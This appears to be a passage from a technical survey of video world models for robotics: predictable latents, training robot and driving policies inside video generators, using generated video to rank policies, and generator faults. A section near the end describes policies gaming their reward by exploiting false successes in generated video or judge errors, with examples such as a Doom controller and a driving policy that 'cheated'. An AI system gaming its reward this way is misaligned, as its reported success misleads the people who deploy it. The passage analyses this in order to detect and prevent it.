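A model can learn features that are easier to predict while still reconstructing pixels. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) started with an artificial example in which each observation contained two numbers that changed according to the agent's actions and 100 numbers of random noise. An encoder trained only to reconstruct the observation kept the noise, and its latent states were as hard to predict as the raw data. An encoder trained only with a contrastive objective kept the two useful numbers and lost almost everything else. Training with both objectives gave latent states that were informative and much easier to predict. However, the noise changed at random at every step, so the example doesn't cover predictable distractions.

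They then used real recordings of robot arms from the Bridge V2 collection. They trained an existing image encoder and decoder further, adding different objectives to the reconstruction loss, and kept the comparison fair by continuing until every decoder reconstructed images equally well. They then trained a diffusion world model on each resulting set of latent states. Adding a penalty for errors in predicting the next latent state lowered the world model's pixel error by 3% on familiar scenes and 14% on robot setups it had not seen. Predicting future pixels instead hardly helped. This comparison is much better controlled than the one between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2, because the starting encoder, the video and the world model were the same throughout.

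The extra objective required about 35 times as many updates to reach the same image quality. Scardecchia and Yang reduced the extra training needed by giving the decoder an earlier frame, much as ContextWM does. With equal amounts of training, the earlier frame and the extra objective together lowered errors by 15% to 24% on unfamiliar setups and at the end of long rollouts.

Scardecchia and Yang also checked whether better predictions made the model more useful for judging robot policies. Three existing policies attempted 17 tasks inside each world model, and a vision-language model judged from the generated video whether they had succeeded. They then compared these success rates with the policies' known results on real robots. The correlation was 0.62 with latent prediction and 0.51 with ordinary reconstruction, a difference within the margin of error. When the diffusion model used two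 steps to generate each frame instead of ten, the correlation was 0.67 with latent prediction and 0.21 with reconstruction. Predictable latent states therefore seem most valuable when video has to be generated with little compute, as it would for a policy that needs a lot of imagined practice.

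## Can an agent be trained inside a video model of real scenes?

Training inside a video model has made physical robots better at their tasks. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on footage of robots and kitchens, but never trained a policy inside the resulting models. In 2026, several groups did train policies inside such models and measured higher success rates on physical robots. The best-documented policies had already learned from demonstrations, so the training improved existing skills rather than teaching them from scratch.

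Most of these policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. A VLA needs a new image each time it chooses actions. A video generator can supply that image, but V-JEPA 2-AC can't readily do so because it predicts features and has no decoder.

### From video generator to practice environment

A general-purpose video generator, such as Google's Veo or NVIDIA's Cosmos, learns from a vast collection of footage to turn a picture or a written description into a plausible clip. Hou and colleagues argue that to be a world model, a generator must also make predictions that change with the robot's actions, in a way that helps the robot choose what to do.

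Engineers train the video model further on robot recordings, with the actions as an extra input. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, order these inputs from concrete to abstract: motor commands, camera movements, codes inferred from unlabelled video, and written instructions. An instruction such as "pick up the cup" may be enough for planning, but a model given only that instruction can't show what happens if the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left.

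The generator also has to run in a loop with the policy. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions, the generator predicts the frames that follow, and the last of those frames becomes the policy's next image. Finally, generated video comes with no reward, so the system needs a way to score the outcome. Some systems use a general vision-language model to check whether the robot succeeded, while others train a separate network to estimate progress.

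### A humanoid that practised in generated video

In *WEVO*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the whole process for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot had to walk to a table and put a bottle in a box, carry a bottle to a basket on the floor, and lift a basket with both hands and move it to a table.

Chen and colleagues began in an ordinary simulator built from a scan of the room. Scripts produced 200 demonstrations of each task, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model learned to imitate them. The robot then attempted each task in the real world, and the researchers kept ten successes and ten failures per task.

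Their generator was DreamDojo, a robot model built on Cosmos and already trained on recordings of the G1. They trained it on 11 hours of simulated "play", in which the robot handled random objects, often badly, or walked and turned. For each task, they then trained it on the 200 simulated demonstrations and the 20 real camera recordings.

Each imagined rollout starts from a real image and repeats these steps:

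1. The policy receives the image, the instruction and the commanded positions of the hands and torso. It outputs 40 movement targets, of which the robot follows the first 24, or 1.2 seconds' worth.
2. A balance controller and a physics simulator calculate how the robot's 43 joints would actually move.
3. The generator receives the image and those joint positions and produces 12 frames, also covering 1.2 seconds.
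4. The last frame goes back to the policy.

A one-minute rollout needs 50 such rounds. The physics simulator handles the robot's body, which engineers know how to model, and the generator has to predict what happens to the bottle.

Another network estimates from the video what fraction p of the task is complete. Because single estimates are noisy, Chen and colleagues smooth them and use the increase as the reward:

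p̃ₜ = 0.7 p̃ₜ₋₁ + 0.3 pₜ

rₜ = p̃ₜ − p̃ₜ₋₁

If smoothed progress is 0.40 and the new estimate is 0.60, smoothed progress rises to 0.46 and the reward is 0.06. The best of the three learning algorithms tested keeps the original policy frozen and trains a small correction to its actions. It ignores negative rewards and adds a bonus when a rollout ends in success. Training ran for 15 rounds of 32 rollouts, always using the latest policy. It took about 12 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, with three quarters of that time spent generating video.

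Chen and colleagues then ran each policy 20 times per task on the physical robot:

| Training after imitation | Bottle to box | Bottle to floor basket | Move basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning from the 20 real recordings | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning in the ordinary simulator | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning in the video model | 85% | 75% | 65% |

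Average success rose from 23.3% to 75.0%. Each policy comes from a single training run, and with 20 trials, one success changes a success rate by five points. Still, the gains are too large to be explained by a few lucky trials.

The policy in the second row, which *WEVO* labels "Real RL", learned from 20 fixed recordings and never tried anything new on the robot. The comparison shows that the recordings were more useful for training a video model than for training the policy directly. It doesn't show that imagined practice is better than the same amount of real practice, which would be slow and risky on a humanoid.

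Fresh rollouts and frequent rewards both helped. Average success was 58.3% when the policy learned from 480 rollouts that the original policy had generated in advance, and 45.0% when the policy received a reward only for finishing the task. Leaving out the simulated play lowered average success to 63.3%.

This is strong evidence that a policy can learn from generated video of a real room. But Chen and colleagues made a separate version of the video model for each task, using recordings from the room where they tested it, and they didn't test it in another room. The video model's broad training helped it adapt from only 20 real recordings.

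### Practising without recordings of the test scene

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a new scene. Its video generator had been trained on a large, mixed collection of robot recordings. A VLA called OpenVLA-OFT was then trained inside the generator, with GPT-4o judging whether each generated video showed a success. A public testing station ran the resulting policy on a physical WidowX arm, with 50 trials on each of four tasks that had not been used in that training.

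| Task | Before practice | After practice in the video model | After practice in an ordinary simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 72% | 32% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 78% | 40% |

The simulator's training set included copies of the test scenes, yet the simulator gave better results only for closing the drawer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two policies also learned from different reward schemes.

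Sharma and colleagues then let the policy practise from a single starting image of the drawer it had to close. Success on the real drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally got worse. They also used an image editor to add clutter to some practice scenes. The resulting policy scored 78%, compared with 74% without the clutter, but it was tested only inside the video model, so we don't know whether it would cope better with a real messy table.

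### A driving policy on public roads

In *World-Gymnast* and *WEVO*, the policy learns from rewards. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), from the driver-assistance software company comma.ai, instead uses a learned model to train a policy by imitation. The policy learns in situations that its own driving has created.

Ordinary imitation fails here because the recordings show only situations that a good driver encountered. If the policy drifts towards the edge of the lane, it reaches a position that hardly appears in the recordings, and with no example of how to recover, it makes further errors.

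The main version of comma.ai's world model has 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute driving clips, or about 6,700 hours. It receives two seconds of past video and the car's position, and generates the next frame. It also receives one second of video from later in the same recorded drive. This gives the model a destination, so if the policy has drifted to the left, the model can predict how a human driver would return to where the recorded car ended up. The policy learns to copy that plan without receiving the future video, so it doesn't need that video to drive.

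Goff and colleagues trained one driving policy inside a video model, one on recordings alone, and one with *reprojection*, which uses estimated depth to redraw recorded frames from a slightly different position. They tested all three policies in a separate driving simulator.

| Policy trained on | Returned to a good lane position | Completed lane change | Error in predicting recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
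| Recordings alone | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Reprojected video | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that best predicted the recorded drives was by far the worst at driving. Training a policy on the consequences of its own mistakes mattered much more than how well it predicted the recordings, and reprojection was as good as the world model in these tests. But reprojection works only within about four metres of the recorded position, and the other cars can't react to what the policy does.

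comma.ai then released both successful policies in openpilot, its driver-assistance system. Over about two months, with a group of 500 users, the world-model policy made 40,026 trips and was switched on for 52.49% of the distance. The reprojection policy's figure was 48.10%. The policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise-control system set the speed and a person supervised. The figures show that people found the policy useful enough to leave on, but they don't measure how safely it drove.

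### Can generated video predict how well a robot will do?

A video model can also help choose between policies before anyone runs them on a robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot data to generate four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot positions. They used the model to simulate eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged the eight-second videos. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on physical robots.

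Veo ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones, but the predictions were too low. Correlation doesn't penalize this. A model that put every policy's success rate 20 percentage points too low would still have a perfect correlation of 1. Researchers could use its predictions to pick the best policy, but not to judge whether that policy was good enough to deploy.

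Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then recreated the scenes physically. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real results across these changes was 0.86. Veo correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. In Veo's videos, the robot also touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Physical tests with props confirmed both dangerous behaviours.

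Other generators make the opposite mistake and predict too much success. *ProWorld* (2026) compares predicted and real success for 12 combinations of policy and task. Its model had a correlation of 0.95, against 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, an earlier robot video model. But the fitted line was:

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points

On that line, a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about one time in ten. Without recordings of failures in the training data, that apparent success rate was 18%. One cause, according to *DreamTrue* (2026), is that a generator may show a failed grasp as a completed one. The paper's training method cut the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a simulator instead of a robot.

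### Objects that vanish and commands that do nothing

Majumdar (2026) writes in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* that all current robot video models have the same faults: objects duplicate, appear from nowhere, disappear or change shape, sometimes after passing behind something else. Majumdar also worked on the Veo tests, where a new object appeared while the gripper was touching a different one.

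An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models*, tested video generators on real robot video, giving them the robot's upcoming motion either as a list of numbers or as a rendered video of the arm. With the rendered arm, the error in the robot's position was 62% lower in one generator and 58% lower in another, but the error in the objects' motion was only 13% and 9% lower. The generators had still not learned how the arm affects the things it touches. In one clip, a released cup rose with the open gripper.

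An and colleagues then had a separate network predict how points on the objects would move in three dimensions and gave its predictions to the generator. Object error fell by another 8.6% and 6.2%. This modest gain suggests that contact remains difficult even with these predictions.

Errors also build up over a long rollout. *DeltaWorld* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes small ones growing until objects drift, pass through each other or bend. Its model predicts only the change from one latent state to the next, so that it can carry over everything that stays still. In early 2026, Majumdar put the limit for good robot video at 20 to 30 seconds. *ProWorld* has since reported stable runs on tasks that often last more than half a minute, and *WEVO* used rollouts of up to a minute. Those rollouts were good enough to improve a policy, but their late frames may not all have been accurate.

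A generator may also respond too weakly to a command. When Goff and colleagues commanded the simulated car to move half a metre sideways, it moved less than that in the generated video. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*World-in-World*, 2025) found that in unfamiliar scenes a generator may produce video that doesn't reflect the action and instead shows whatever its original training makes likely. A robot can't use the generator to compare two plans if both lead to the same video.

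One way to correct this is to show the video model what different actions do from the same starting point. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) describes a repair learned from simulated examples of this kind. Policies trained in the original and repaired models then ran on a real robot in four scenes, with 50 trials each per scene and an operator who didn't know which policy was running. Policies trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0% of trials, compared with 76.5% for those trained in the repaired model. This is unusually clean evidence that the quality of the video model affects what the policy learns.

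### Good-looking video and useful video

Video can look realistic without obeying physics. Kang and colleagues examined this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), which *World-in-World* cites alongside its own examples of generated video that breaks physical rules. The distinction still matters as generators improve. On *WorldArena* (2026), a more recent benchmark, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 score highest for visual quality but show only limited improvement on measures that matter for robots.

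*World-in-World* tests in simulated environments whether video generators help an agent choose actions. The agent proposes several plans, a generator produces a video of each, and the agent carries out the plan with the best predicted result. The test therefore covers planning at decision time, not training an agent inside the generator.

When the task was finding a place from a photograph, success rose from 35.4% without a video model to 46.5% with the best one. Generated video helped much less with handling objects. A vision-language model controlling a robot arm succeeded in 44.5% of 200 episodes on its own and 46.5% with the best video model, a difference of four episodes. Generators with no extra training on robot actions gave no improvement. A weaker policy's success rate rose much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the benefit depends partly on how much room the policy has to improve.

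Zhang and colleagues also compared the generators on a task where the agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object. Success correlated more closely with how faithfully the video followed the agent's actions than with how good it looked. Training a generator on more examples of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better pretrained one.

### How a policy can exploit the generator

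Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. In a video model, an attempt can earn a reward because the action would work in reality, because the generator wrongly shows it working, or because the judge wrongly scores the video as a success, and the policy receives no signal that distinguishes these cases.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the generator wrongly shows 10% of its failures as successes. Out of 100 rollouts, ten would be rewarded for real successes and nine for false ones, so almost half of the rewarded behaviour would fail on a robot. If the policy succeeded 80% of the time, there would be 80 real successes and only two false ones. This error is therefore most harmful when the policy has the most to learn. False successes may also become more common during training, because training favours any movement that reliably produces them.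 Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller, for example, learned to move in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting.

For the newer video models, there are more warnings that a policy may succeed in imagination and fail on a robot than direct evidence that this happens. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, and Sharma and colleagues both give this warning, but neither group measured how often it happens. Goff and colleagues did find that a policy could "cheat" in their reprojection simulator. The distortions in the picture depended on how far the car had moved from its recorded path, so the policy could use them to predict the correct steering. To prevent this, Goff and colleagues limited the information reaching the policy to about 700 bits.

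Chen and colleagues suspect that exploitation also explains why practice in their ordinary simulator made the humanoid worse. They saw no sign of exploitation with their video model, as success in the generated rollouts and success on the robot rose together during training. Exploitation would raise success in the rollouts but not on the robot. Checking for this requires regular tests on the robot, so a video model reduces the need for hardware but doesn't remove it.

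Copying the videos that look successful is not a safe alternative. When Sharma and colleagues tried it, the success rate stayed at 17% or below on both eggplant tasks. *WEVO* and *GroundedDream* both train the generator on failures, which should help because it then has examples of missed grasps.

*GroundedDream* also corrects the generator before training the policy. A second network compares generated videos with recordings of the same actions, and the generator learns to reduce the differences. On four real tasks, including stacking cups and inserting a test tube, training in the corrected generator raised average success by 20 percentage points, compared with only 8 in the uncorrected one.

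### Should a world model predict pixels?

LeCun's argument against predicting pixels also applies to these generators, and more strongly for longer videos. Liu and colleagues see the pixel-count problem where objects make contact, since a few pixels there may decide whether a task succeeds. They cite a study in which 100 times more training video brought only limited improvement in how objects interact.

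Majumdar found the case for predicting features convincing before working with video models, but now defends predicting pixels for the near future. Predicting the next frame is a clearly defined task, and a model can't solve it by collapsing every input to the same representation. A vision-language model can check the generated frames, and an image editor can create new test scenes. Existing robot policies can use generated frames directly. Film and social media companies will pay for better generators whether or not robots need them.

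Majumdar also counts the standard measures of image quality in favour of video models, but *World-in-World* shows that a generator can do well on them without helping an agent much. Today's policies need images because of how they are designed, but a policy can work from latent states instead, as Dreamer's does. The commercial argument is harder to answer, because a robotics laboratory can adapt a generator that it could not have afforded to train.

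Majumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for another two or three years. Majumdar bets that feature prediction will be a critical part of robot world models in about five years, when robots attempt longer tasks, but expects the two approaches to work together even then. *GroundedDream* already combines them by generating pixels for the policy and using V-JEPA 2's features to compare its videos with the recordings.

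Liu and colleagues used simulated tasks to test whether V-JEPA 2's features mattered. They measured how often the model's video of a successful action sequence scored higher than its video of a failed one. This happened 79.1% of the time without the comparison, 79.3% when they compared the generator's own compressed image codes, and 84.9% when they compared V-JEPA 2's features.
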